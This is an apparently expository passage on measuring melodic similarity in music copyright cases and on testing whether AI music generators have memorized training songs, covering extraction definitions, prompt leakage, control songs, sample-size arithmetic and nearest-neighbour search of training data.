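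Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, came closest to doing this. They collected 40 disputes from 1915 to 2018 in seven jurisdictions, 30 of them American. The outcome was no infringement in 22 and infringement in 18, so always answering "no infringement" would be right 55 percent of the time. With a cutoff of 44.6 percent, fitted to these same cases, PMI was right in 30 of them, or 75 percent. It identified 14 of the 18 infringements and wrongly flagged six of the other 22 cases. It was right in only 27 cases with the 50 percent cutoff from 2018, and in 28 with a cutoff from the team's own pilot study. Even these two tests were lenient, because some of the 40 cases had helped to set the earlier cutoffs.

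They also ran Musly, an open-source program that compares the overall sound of two recordings, chiefly their timbre. It was right in 27 cases with a fitted cutoff and 24 with the earlier one.

The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen infringing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-infringing pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PMI had an AUC of 0.69 on the 20 cases and 0.73 on the 40, and Musly had 0.66. These are better than chance but well below what a forensic test should achieve.

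More elaborate similarity scores have achieved higher agreement. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*, reviewed as many as 314 cases and kept 108 for analysis. They split melodies into recurring chunks, much as language software splits text into word parts, and weighted the chunks by rarity and by how prominently the two songs share them. They reported 94 percent agreement on the 17 cases of Yuan's pilot study, compared with 71 percent for PMI, and 79 percent on 39 of the 40 later cases. But they tried several dictionary sizes, weightings and normalizations, and reported the best settings separately for each set of cases. With so many settings to choose from, a method can fit 17 cases well without working as well on others, and most of the advantage over PMI disappeared on the 39 later cases.

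| Method | Cases | Agreement at the best cutoff | Agreement with an earlier cutoff | Always answering "no infringement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity-weighted score, Pendzich and Müllensiefen | 20 | 90% | none reported | 65% |
| PMI, Savage and colleagues | 20 | 80% | none reported | 65% |
| PMI, Yuan and colleagues | 40 | 75% | 68–70% | 55% |
| Musly, Yuan and colleagues | 40 | 68% | 60% | 55% |
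| Melodic chunks, Park and colleagues | 39 | 79% | none reported | 54% |

### What listeners hear

Yuan and colleagues asked 51 people to judge the same 40 disputes. One group of 28 heard excerpts of the actual recordings, about 25 seconds long on average. The other 23 heard only the melodies, played on a synthesized piano in the same key and at the same tempo, and read the lyrics as text. The participants first read instructions adapted from those given to American juries. They then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 and said whether the second song infringed the first.

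On average, participants agreed with the court 57.9 percent of the time with full audio, 57.5 percent with melody alone and 51.5 percent with lyrics alone. The researchers had expected the melody-only version to match the courts best, because judges have traditionally treated melody as decisive. Answering "no infringement" every time would have matched the courts about as often as participants did with full audio or melody alone.

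The participants were reluctant to call anything infringement, so their ratings were more informative than their yes-or-no answers. When the researchers averaged the full-audio ratings and chose the cutoff that best matched the verdicts, the result agreed with the courts 83 percent of the time. This is the figure to compare with PMI's 75 percent, and it favors the humans, but it depends on pooling 28 people's ratings and fitting the cutoff to the verdicts. A typical participant was right 58 percent of the time. The participants were also mostly Chinese speakers without much musical training, judging mostly American disputes.

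PMI correlated fairly closely with listeners' ratings when they heard only the melody (0.77), but less closely when they heard the full audio (0.41). Musly's scores had almost no correlation with the ratings in any condition, although Musly had done well in earlier contests on general musical similarity.

People can make that mistake too. Jamie Lund, a law professor at St. Mary's University, tested this in an experiment described in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. She took two pairs of songs from real lawsuits, one of them *Swirsky v. Carey*, and asked people whether the compositions were substantially similar. One group heard the two songs of a pair in a similar tempo, orchestration, key and style, while the other heard the same compositions in contrasting performances. The notes at issue were the same for both groups, so their answers should have been too.

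For one pair, 86 percent of the first group found the songs substantially similar, and 85 percent of the second group found that they were not. The effect was weaker for the second pair. Yuan and colleagues point out that Lund tested only two disputes and used synthesized versions, so her experiment can't show whether people judge similarity better or worse from the original recordings.

Still, an effect of that size matters when listening for regurgitation in AI output, where a memorized melody may reappear in a new genre. How much listeners agree about AI output is a separate question and depends on how the audit is run.

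Lund's result also suggests that full-audio ratings may have predicted the verdicts best because jurors hear performances too. If tempo and orchestration swayed both the jurors and Yuan's participants, the two groups would agree more often even if neither was right about the composition. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it could account for at most part of the agreement, because judges rather than juries decided some of the 40 cases.

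Expert testimony may not correct such errors. In *Do Experts Matter?*, a behavioral experiment with a simulated copyright trial, musicologists who testified for opposing sides had little or no effect on participants, though a court-appointed musicologist had a significant effect on those without musical training. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia expect people to find two works substantially similar more often after someone points out the supposed similarities, as a plaintiff's lawyer does, and they propose to test this.

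### Verdicts as an answer key

Similarity is only one of the things that decide a court case. Savage and colleagues found non-melodic explanations for all four of PMI's errors on the 20 cases. In one, the rapper Biz Markie had sampled a piano part, so the melodies hardly mattered. In another, Michael Bolton's chorus scored 36 percent against an Isley Brothers song with the same title, but the opening phrase scored 86 percent. The third, *Selle v. Gibb*, scored 61 percent, but the court decided it on access. In the fourth, a record company accused John Fogerty of copying his own earlier song, and both melodies consist mostly of two notes, so they would match about half the time by chance.

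These explanations are plausible, but the 16 successes need the same scrutiny, because explaining away only the failures makes any method look better than it is. *Repp v. Webber*, a claim against Andrew Lloyd Webber, had a PMI of 45 percent, which correctly indicated no infringement. But Yuan and colleagues describe the melodic similarities in that case as remarkable, and say the defendants won by showing how unlikely they were to have known the earlier song. Park and colleagues cite two more of the 20 cases, *Ellis v. Diffie* and *Intersong-USA v. CBS*, as ones where access or the protectability of the melody affected the result. All three count as successes for PMI, though the courts may have decided them on grounds other than melodic similarity.

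Cases that reach judgment are also an unrepresentative sample. When Yuan and colleagues selected their cases in 2021, the Music Copyright Infringement Resource held 301. Only 40 met their criteria, which included a final decision on similarity and recordings of both songs. Most disputes never reach a final decision. Plaintiffs drop hopeless claims and defendants settle when their defense is hopeless, which leaves courts with the ambiguous cases. The 40 do include one obvious case. The choruses of two Japanese songs, "Hachigatsu no Rainy" and "M.A.K.E.", have identical melodies, and the second song's publisher admitted infringement without a court ruling.

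In the pilot study, Yuan's team also included random pairs, which matched a defendant's song with an unrelated plaintiff's song. Participants judged nearly all of these correctly but only 50 to 60 percent of the disputed pairs, so the poor scores on court cases come partly from the difficulty of the cases. A whole chorus regurgitated verbatim would be much easier to recognize than the similarity in "Blurred Lines". A cutoff that separates winners from losers among disputed pairs also may not be the right one for telling a copied song from an unrelated one.

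In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, McBrearty (2023) questioned, from a practitioner's perspective, why agreement with verdicts should be the goal, since verdicts can be wrong. He thinks the "Blurred Lines" verdict was wrong and would count disagreement with it as correct, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. He also objected that Yuan's team left out disputes over whether the earlier song's material was protectable at all, arguing that every finding of substantial similarity involves weighing commonplace material against sheer overlap.

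McBrearty's musical objection is that PMI ignores harmony. The "signature phrases" of "Got to Give It Up" and "Blurred Lines" score 45 percent, but Gaye's phrase comes over the tonic, the home chord, while the phrase in "Blurred Lines" comes over the dominant, the chord that pulls most strongly toward home. McBrearty argues that the same pitch has a different musical meaning over each chord, so the score overstates how alike the matching notes are. He was equally unhappy that PMI ignores rhythm.

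The evidence on rhythm is mixed. Savage and colleagues cite earlier work in which rhythm added little, whereas Park and colleagues got their best result on the 39 cases by combining pitch and rhythm. Musicologize is surely right about harmony in songs like these two, where the only dispute is over a few shared pitches. Harmony matters less when a model reproduces a long passage, since the model will usually reproduce the chords too. Musicologize's later page, *How Similar Does a Song Have to Be to Infringe Copyright?*, adds that a tool might report 40 percent similarity between two songs that both took a phrase from an older folk tune. This flaw is fatal in a test for infringement, but in a test for memorization a search for the older tune can often correct it.

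Yuan and colleagues call their reliance on past cases a crucial limitation, and suggest building better test sets from cover songs or from songs altered by known amounts. Hwang and Hwang (2026) take the second approach in *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach*. They plan to write five 30-second piano tracks and change the melody, rhythm and chords by roughly 0, 30, 50 or 100 percent, in 62 combinations. Listeners will rate the similarity of 15 random pairs and say whether each is plagiarism. The study has no results yet, but because the researchers would know what they had changed, it would show which feature most influences listeners' judgments.

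Good results on artificial pairs may not show that a comparison is legally valid. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes ten AI evaluators that score similarity between literary texts under European copyright law. The evaluators agreed closely with the intended answers on test pairs that the researchers had written. The researchers count this as evidence of stable measurement but not of legal validity, for which they want expert-annotated benchmarks.

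### What a judge would ask

American federal courts admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *The Critical Role of Statistics* (2018) notes that the rule covers all "specialized" knowledge as well as science, so it applies to musicologists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court listed factors that trial judges may consider. According to *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, these include whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, and whether standards control its use. Some judges take these factors seriously. In 2008, Judge Jed Rakoff asked a firearms examiner, "What's your error rate?" (Skene, *Up to the Courts*, 2018).

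PMI would do well on some of these questions. Researchers have tested it more than once and published the results, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Its error rate is also available, but it is high, at 25 to 32 percent on the 40 cases, and it measures how often PMI disagreed with the courts, not how often it was wrong about copying.

The comparison's weakest point is probably the lack of standards for choosing which passages to compare. The "Blurred Lines" melodies score 45 percent on the signature phrase and 19 percent in full. Michael Bolton's chorus can score 36 or 86 percent, which fall on opposite sides of every cutoff these researchers have used. Two experts could apply the same formula correctly and reach opposite results because they chose different passages.

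A musicologist working by ear and notation would have more trouble answering Rakoff's question. None of these studies gave the song pairs to practicing forensic musicologists. Eleven of Yuan's 51 participants had more than two years of musical experience and did about as well as the others, but this is weak evidence of how professionals would do. *Forensic Musicology*, an overview from the Audio Engineering Society's library, concluded that the field had "no stated methodology" for reaching an objective determination.

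In *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation*, Yen (2024) thinks musicologists are well qualified to identify formal similarities and to help jurors understand whether those similarities suggest copying, but that their opinions on whether the defendant actually copied are too unreliable to be admissible under the federal rules. That distinction seems right on current evidence. Applying it in *Selle v. Gibb* would have let in the expert's count of matching notes and kept out his opinion on independent composition.

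Measuring how often such opinions are wrong would require a blind test. Several musicologists would judge the same pairs without knowing who was paying or which pairs involved copying, and the testers would count their errors and disagreements. With human songwriters, there will always be doubt about which pairs involved copying. The developer of a music generator can avoid this problem by training two models that differ only in whether a particular song was in the training data, then giving the musicologists outputs from both.

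## Defining memorization and drawing outputs from the model

Outsiders can't train a second version of a commercial generator without a particular song, and developers can rarely afford to for more than a few songs. Researchers have worked out definitions that take less computation to test, mostly for language models, but few developers of music generators measure memorization at all, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. A song can also count as memorized under one definition but not another.

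### Four definitions

The cheapest test is verbatim extraction from a prefix. A researcher takes a passage from the training data and cuts it in two. The model receives the first part, the prefix, and continues it by always taking the most probable next token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation equals the second part, the suffix, token for token:

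continuation of the prefix = suffix

Language-model researchers often make the prefix and the suffix 50 tokens each. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the field's accepted minimum for a match to count as evidence. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) describes earlier experiments he and his co-authors ran with such tests. Larger models reproduced more of their training data, repeated passages came out more often, and 500-word prompts recovered more than 50-word prompts. In a music test, the researcher would play the model the first line of Anna's song and check whether it continues with the second.

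One wrong token makes this test fail. Near-verbatim extraction allows some differences:

distance(continuation, suffix) ≤ ε

ε is the tolerance. The distance is often the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Google's report on its Gemma 3 language model allows an edit distance of 10 percent, as the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) notes. Carlini's team needed a tolerance for image generators, which almost never reproduce a picture pixel for pixel. The same is true of music generators that produce continuous values instead of tokens.

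For a song, the tester also has to decide whether to compare recordings or compositions. The edit distance between audio tokens measures how closely an output reproduces a recording, while the edit distance between notes, written as scale numbers, measures how closely it reproduces a composition. The metal band's line, 1 1 5 5 6 7 6 5, differs from Anna's 1 1 5 5 6 6 5 only by an inserted 7, although hardly any audio tokens in the two recordings would match.

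Greedy decoding is also a poor guide to what users get, because generators normally choose tokens at random. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, took this into account by asking how many outputs a user would need. They first calculate p, the chance that a single output reproduces the suffix, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token in turn:

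p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A passage is discoverably extractable, for a given number of outputs n and a required chance c, if

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ c

Hayes and colleagues call the measure (n, p)-discoverable extraction, where p is the required chance. Here the required chance is c, and p is always the chance per output.

One of their examples shows how greedy decoding can miss memorized text. The language model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at 36 positions in a row and second at the next. Greedy decoding chose a wrong token there and never returned to the passage, but random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time. On 10,000 e-mails from the training data of a smaller Pythia model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent, and unlimited sampling would have extracted about 9 percent. The choice of measure also changed the order of two other models, with Pythia 1B having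 a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but a lower one under sampling.

Requiring an exact match is a much bigger problem in audio than in text. A codec may turn five seconds of sound into some 2,000 tokens. A model that gave each correct token a 99 percent probability would still get all 2,000 right only about twice in a billion outputs, even though many of the other outputs might sound the same. A test on audio therefore needs to sample repeatedly and accept near matches, and p is then the total probability of every sequence close enough to the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 1 13B continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby* verbatim 14.3 percent of the time, and that including two slightly different continuations brought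 the total to at least 35.8 percent.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to diffusion language models by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens at the steps where it fills them in. A music generator that removes noise from continuous values has no token probabilities, so the tester has to draw outputs and count how many match the training data.

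The fourth definition is counterfactual memorization, the comparison between models trained with and without a song:

memorization of a song = average score of models trained with it − average score of models trained without it

The score can be p or any other measure of how well a model reproduces the song. The formula uses averages because chance in training makes two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Of the four definitions, only this one directly measures the effect of including the song in the training data. Some methods estimate the effect of removing one work without retraining, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, consider them not yet reliable enough to base royalties on. They point out that only retraining can verify such an estimate.

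### One song, opposite verdicts

Suppose a model was trained on Anna's recording of a song and on forty covers, karaoke tracks and lesson videos of it. A tester prompts the model with her first line and compares the notes it generates next with her second line, 4 4 3 3 2 2 1. The most probable continuation adds one passing note. Under random sampling, one output in 176 matches the line exactly. For discoverable extraction, the tester requires a 95 percent chance of extracting the line.

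| Definition | Finding | Memorized? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction from a prefix | The most probable continuation has one note too many | No |
| Near-verbatim extraction, one edit allowed | The same continuation is one edit away | Yes |
| Discoverable extraction, 100 outputs | 43% chance of at least one exact line | No |
| Discoverable extraction, 1,000 outputs | 99.7% chance of at least one exact line | Yes |
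| Counterfactual, leaving out Anna's recording | The rate falls from 1 in 176 to 1 in 180 | No |
| Counterfactual, leaving out every version of the song | The rate falls from 1 in 176 to 1 in 100,000 | Yes |

None of these verdicts is a mistake. The last two differ because the model learns the same notes from the covers, so Anna's own recording has almost no effect on the melody. If she wants to know whether the model memorized her composition, the developer should remove every version of it from the training data. If her record label wants to know whether the model memorized the recording, the developer should remove only that recording and score the sound of the outputs as well as the notes.

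The third and fourth verdicts depend only on how long the tester keeps trying. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition with two requirements. The model must reproduce the item more readily than comparable material from outside the training data, and a tester must be almost certain to obtain the item within a realistic number of attempts. The paper doesn't prescribe that number, which should depend on the dispute. A hundred attempts might be the right limit for a question about ordinary users. There is no natural limit for a question about what the model's parameters contain.

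They also found a big gap between the two requirements. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, passages covering 68.5 percent of the book were more probable under Llama 3.1 70B than anything in a comparable book from outside the training data. Passages that a tester could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 percent. Researchers could measure the rest because Meta publishes the model's parameters, which lets anyone calculate p without drawing outputs. A tester of a commercial music generator sees only the outputs and will probably miss much of what the model has memorized.

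The choice of songs matters as much as the definition. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated p for the second half of the window given the first half. The 200 books came from a collection of nearly 200,000, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized on average only about 0.6 percent of passages from that collection. For the same model, passages with p of at least 1 percent covered 91 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book but less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Neither J. K. Rowling nor a country singer like Tony Justice could therefore learn much about their own work from an average over a whole catalog.

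### What the prompt supplies

Before counting a match as evidence of memorization, a tester has to exclude whatever the prompt contained. A chatbot that repeats a sentence from *Harry Potter* when a user tells it to has only followed an instruction. In their work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues asked the language model OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both sets equally well.

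Other leaks are harder to notice. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper Cooper critiques, gave language models detailed plot summaries of book passages and asked for prose in the author's style. It discounted any run of five words that already appeared in the summary. But if a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a marsh, a competent model can write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without ever having seen the book. Cooper regards the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine extraction, since no one could assemble those from a summary. However, the paper's headline figures depend on the short matches, which could come from the summary alone.

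The same reasoning applies to the four main ways of prompting a music generator.

**Continuation of a training clip.** Asking the model to continue a training clip is the closest equivalent of prompting with a text prefix. The clip supplies the key, the tempo, the instruments, the singer's voice and usually the chord pattern. Because songs repeat, it can also supply the melody. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" ends with its opening line, so a model that heard the first line can copy it at the end without having memorized anything. The tester should score only material that the clip does not contain, such as the middle of the song ("Up above the world so high"). Even then, a model could guess the middle's notes, 5 5 4 4 3 3 2, from the second line, which also steps down in pairs. A model that is good at guessing would do equally well on a song it had never encountered, so the controls below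 can measure the effect of guessing.

**Title and genre.** A request for a children's song called "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" contains no notes. The genre accounts for a slow pulse, a major key and simple chords, and the title may account for a few words, so a long melodic match would be strong evidence of memorization. Carlini gives a similar example from image generation. Prompted only with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a photograph of her from its training data, and he thinks the only possible explanation is that the model had stored it. But a vague prompt can lead to many different songs, so p may be tiny even for a song the model has memorized.

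Prompting with full lyrics narrows the possible outputs far more, and lyric prompts have made deployed systems reproduce training songs, as Kim and colleagues note. A match in the words is not evidence of memorization, because the user supplied them. The words also constrain the rhythm. "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" has seven syllables, with stresses on the first, third, fifth and seventh. The obvious way to sing it is with six equal notes and a long one, which is exactly the rhythm of the familiar tune. Line breaks and labels such as "chorus" supply much of the form. The lyrics do not supply the pitches, so an output that followed the tune's scale degrees, 1 1 5 5 6 6 5, would still be evidence of memorization.

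An output may resemble an artist's records because the lyrics in the prompt pointed to that artist, even if the model has memorized none of the songs. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the open song generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 popular artists, with the artists' names disguised. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the lyrics identified the artist 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing and 8.5 percent for a classifier that used only word counts. A similar classifier identified the artist from the generated audio 11 percent of the time. Vohra and colleagues could not check whether the songs were in ACE-Step's training data, which its developers have not documented.

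**Audio context.** Some generators add a part to music that the user supplies. Kim and colleagues built one called MixAudio, which takes no text. For each new stem (the separate track of one instrument or voice), it takes a clip of one or two seconds to set the sound and usually a mix of the other stems, which they call the context.

They measured what each input supplies by replacing the clip or the context and keeping the other. When they replaced the clip, timbre similarity to the old clip fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the level of unrelated clips, and the harmony did not change. When they replaced the context, the harmony followed the new context and the timbre hardly changed. A tester should therefore give little weight to chords that match the context or timbre that matches the clip as evidence of memorization.

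Even when an output clearly matches a training recording, it can be impossible to tell whether the model copied the prompt or reproduced the recording from memory. Kim and colleagues examined 994 stems from MixAudio and confirmed 32 reproductions of training recordings. In 31 of them, the training recording was a duplicate of the one the prompt clip came from, so listening can't settle which source the model used. The remaining stem reproduced a recording that was not among the inputs. The reproduction recurred in all eight reruns with the original context and in none of the eight without it, so the context apparently triggered it.

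### Controls

A control repeats the procedure in a case where memorization is impossible or much less likely. The most important control uses songs known to be outside the training data. The tester cuts the songs, prompts the model, samples outputs and scores them in the same way, and any matches show how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

The length of the match greatly affects how much memorization a test appears to find. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written after the training data ended. When they asked for the next ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.5 percent of the training passages, but the test would also have flagged about 1.8 percent of the outside passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.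 Testing only the training passages would have favored the shorter length, because it gave ten times as many hits.

Cooper and colleagues' earlier work on books used two kinds of controls. They tested Llama models on four books published after the training data ended, and they tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on the books from the training collection. Apart from boilerplate and popular quotations, neither control produced a passage that they would have counted as memorized. Phi 4 did reproduce parts of one book that quote the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, but it had probably learned these from other sources.

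A new song can likewise borrow old material, such as a hook from a hit or a line from a hymn. The tester should look for these borrowings and remove them from the control, as Cooper and colleagues did when they found lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. Otherwise, the control would contain material the model had memorized, and the false-alarm rate would look too high.

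It is hard to find songs that a commercial generator has not trained on. Stober and Dornis report that Suno told a court its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, apart from those behind paywalls and similar barriers. The safest controls are songs released after the model, or unreleased songs that a tester commissions. They should resemble the song under test as closely as possible. For a living artist, a tester can use a later song by the same artist. Chuck Berry died in 2017, so a tester studying "Johnny B. Goode" would have to use new rock and roll by other writers, which is a looser match, and say so.

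With enough controls, the comparison yields an error rate of the kind that Judge Rakoff asked for. Cooper and colleagues use this formula:

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the song) / (number of controls + 1)

If Anna's song outscores all 19 control songs, the result is 1/20, or 5 percent, which is the chance that a song the model had never encountered would outscore 19 others like it. With 99 controls, the smallest possible result is 1 percent. The formula holds only if the controls are comparable and the tester chose the scoring rule before seeing the results.

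The formula also works with melodies. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) describes a system that writes tunes as text. To check it, a program finds the longest sequence of notes that each output shares, in order, with a training piece. The sequence may skip notes, and the encoding ignores the key. As a baseline, the same program compares human-written pieces withheld from training with the training pieces. If the outputs overlap with the training data no more than the withheld pieces do, the overlap probably comes from common style.

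Lyric prompts need separate controls. The first is newly written lyrics with the same number of syllables, stresses, rhymes and sections as the original. The new words should also imitate the original writer's manner, because Vohra and colleagues' findings suggest that vocabulary alone can point to an artist. Suppose that Anna's words produce her melody in eight of 176 outputs, and the new words never do. A learned link between her words and her tune is then a better explanation than the rhythm and style of the lyrics. If the new words also produce the tune, the model may have memorized it so thoroughly that a lullaby prompt is enough, or the tune may be a common response to any lullaby prompt. Control songs and a search of earlier music can help to decide between these explanations.

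The second control uses other settings of the same text. For example, Americans and the British usually sing the carol "Away in a Manger" to different tunes. Both tunes are in triple time, which suits the words, but their melodies differ. Comparing them gives some idea of how much of the music the words determine. For a modern song, a tester could pay several songwriters who have never heard it to set the lyrics to music. If their melodies resemble the original about as much as the model's outputs do, the words explain the resemblance. Neither control is perfect, because songwriters bring habits from other music, but the model does too, and the control should capture those habits.

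### How many outputs a test needs

If each output has a chance p of reproducing the song, it has a chance 1 − p of failing to. The chance that n independent outputs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take p = 1/176. A tester who draws 176 outputs might expect to see one hit, and on average would. But the chance of at least one is 1 − (175/176)¹⁷⁶, which is only 63 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the probability of failing every time must fall to 5 percent:

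(175/176)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(175/176) ≈ 526

| Chance per output | At least one hit in 2 outputs | At least one hit in 100 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 75% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 176 | 1.1% | 43% | 526 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 2,995 |

The second column corresponds to a single request on Suno's website, which returns two songs. Someone who types in a song's lyrics once, listens to both results and hears nothing familiar has learned very little. Failing to extract an item doesn't imply that the model hasn't memorized it, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also emphasizes. After n outputs without a hit, the tester can still be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/n. No hits in 176 outputs means p is probably under 1.7 percent, or 1 in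 59.

One hit in 176 outputs is consistent with a hit probability p anywhere from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 32, so the next tester might need anywhere from 95 to 21,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing another. Measuring p takes many more outputs than detecting a hit. Cooper and colleagues, in their work on near-verbatim extraction, estimate that measuring p reliably when it is 0.1 percent takes about 100,000 outputs, enough for about a hundred hits.

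Small samples can still be decisive when the difference is large. In the MixAudio test, eight hits in eight runs with the original context imply that p was probably at least 69 percent, while no hits in eight runs without it imply that p was probably at most 31 percent. The context clearly mattered, but eight reruns can't show that the reproduction never happens without it.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that outputs are independent. Neither is guaranteed with a commercial product, because the company can change the model or its filters during the test. A tester should finish quickly, record the model version, and run the controls on the same days as the song.

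### Keeping every output

The sampling formula applies to false matches as well as real ones. Suppose that the tester counts any output above a certain melodic similarity to Anna's song as a hit, and that 1 percent of unrelated lullabies exceed it by chance. If the tester draws 100 outputs and presents only the most similar one, the chance that it exceeds the cutoff is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, even if the model has never encountered her song. A musicologist can't detect this problem by comparing that one output with the original. He would also need to know that there were 99 others, and how similar they were.

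The tester must keep and score every output, including the dull ones and both songs from each request. Chance can explain one weak match in 100 outputs but not 30, and a tester who keeps only the best output can't tell these cases apart. The control songs need the same number of outputs as the song under test, so that the best of 100 is compared with the best of 100.

A related error is to generate songs until the first hit and then report "one in N." This overstates the rate on average, because early hits produce very high estimates. If the true rate is 1 in 176, the average estimate is about 3 percent, five times too high. Deciding on the number of outputs beforehand avoids this.

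Adding up fragments from many outputs can also create an apparent match. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, researchers drew 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book and marked every word of the book that fell within a five-word match in any of them. They reported that models reproduced up to 85–90 percent of a book. Cooper objected that such a total combines scattered phrases from about a hundred books' worth of generated text. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 percent, although no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its excerpt. He also noted that nobody had applied the procedure to books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much coverage chance and the summaries produce.

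In a hundred generated lullabies, one might share its first bar with Anna's song and another the third, until every bar of her song has a match somewhere, though nobody would recognize it in any of them. Fragments can count as evidence only if the same procedure finds far fewer of them in the control songs.

Accurate counts can still produce misleading percentages. Carlini's team chose 350,000 images that were likely to be in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 outputs for each, and found 109 of the images among the results. Lawyers for AI companies have described this as 109 duplicates out of 175 million generated images. Carlini says the right denominator is 350,000, which makes the rate 500 times higher. But he warns against using even that figure as a general rate, because his team was looking for private information and counted only near-perfect copies. His earlier work on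 the language model GPT-2 has also been misread. His team confirmed 600 memorized passages, which some people cite as 600 out of several billion, but the team had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand, and a third of those were memorized.

These papers look for the worst case and report a lower bound, as Carlini stresses. They show that models sometimes reproduce training data, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter it. To measure that frequency, a music tester has to use ordinary prompts and report hits per output. To estimate how many songs a model has memorized, the tester has to draw songs at random from a catalog and report hits per song, along with the number of attempts at each. Either way, a useful record includes every prompt, the model version and settings, all the outputs with their scores, and a rule for counting hits that was written down before the first song was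 generated.

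## Searching the training data for a source

The tests so far start from a known song. A tester who suspects that a model memorized Anna's song can prompt for it and compare the outputs with her recording. But someone who requests a country ballad and gets an oddly familiar chorus has no known song to compare it with. If the model copied the chorus, the source is somewhere in the training data, and finding it there would also settle the question of access. Suno's training data contains tens of millions of recordings, too many for anyone to hear. Developers therefore have a program compare the output with every recording, and they may then listen to the closest matches.

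The program will always return a closest recording, even when the model copied nothing. Which recording that is depends on what the program measures.

### From an output to its nearest neighbor

The steps that Kim and colleagues used to audit their generator, MixAudio, are fairly typical.

1. The program cuts the output and every training recording into overlapping windows. Theirs last 20 seconds and start every five seconds, so a three-minute song gives 33 windows.
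2. A neural network turns each window into an audio embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the clip.
3. The program compares every window of the output with every window of a training recording and keeps the best score.
4. It repeats this for all the training recordings. The recording with the best score is the output's nearest neighbor, and that score becomes the output's own.
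5. People listen to the outputs whose scores pass a threshold.

The windows matter because a model may reproduce only a chorus, and a single embedding of the whole song would blend the chorus with everything around it. The usual score for two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, each treated as an arrow in space. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. The two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Some models use the distance between the embeddings instead, so a lower score means a closer match.

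Comparing one three-minute output with ten million songs of the same length means checking about 11 billion pairs of windows. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) made this kind of search practical in *Exploring Musical Roots* by loading five million embeddings into a vector database, which finds the nearest ones in milliseconds.

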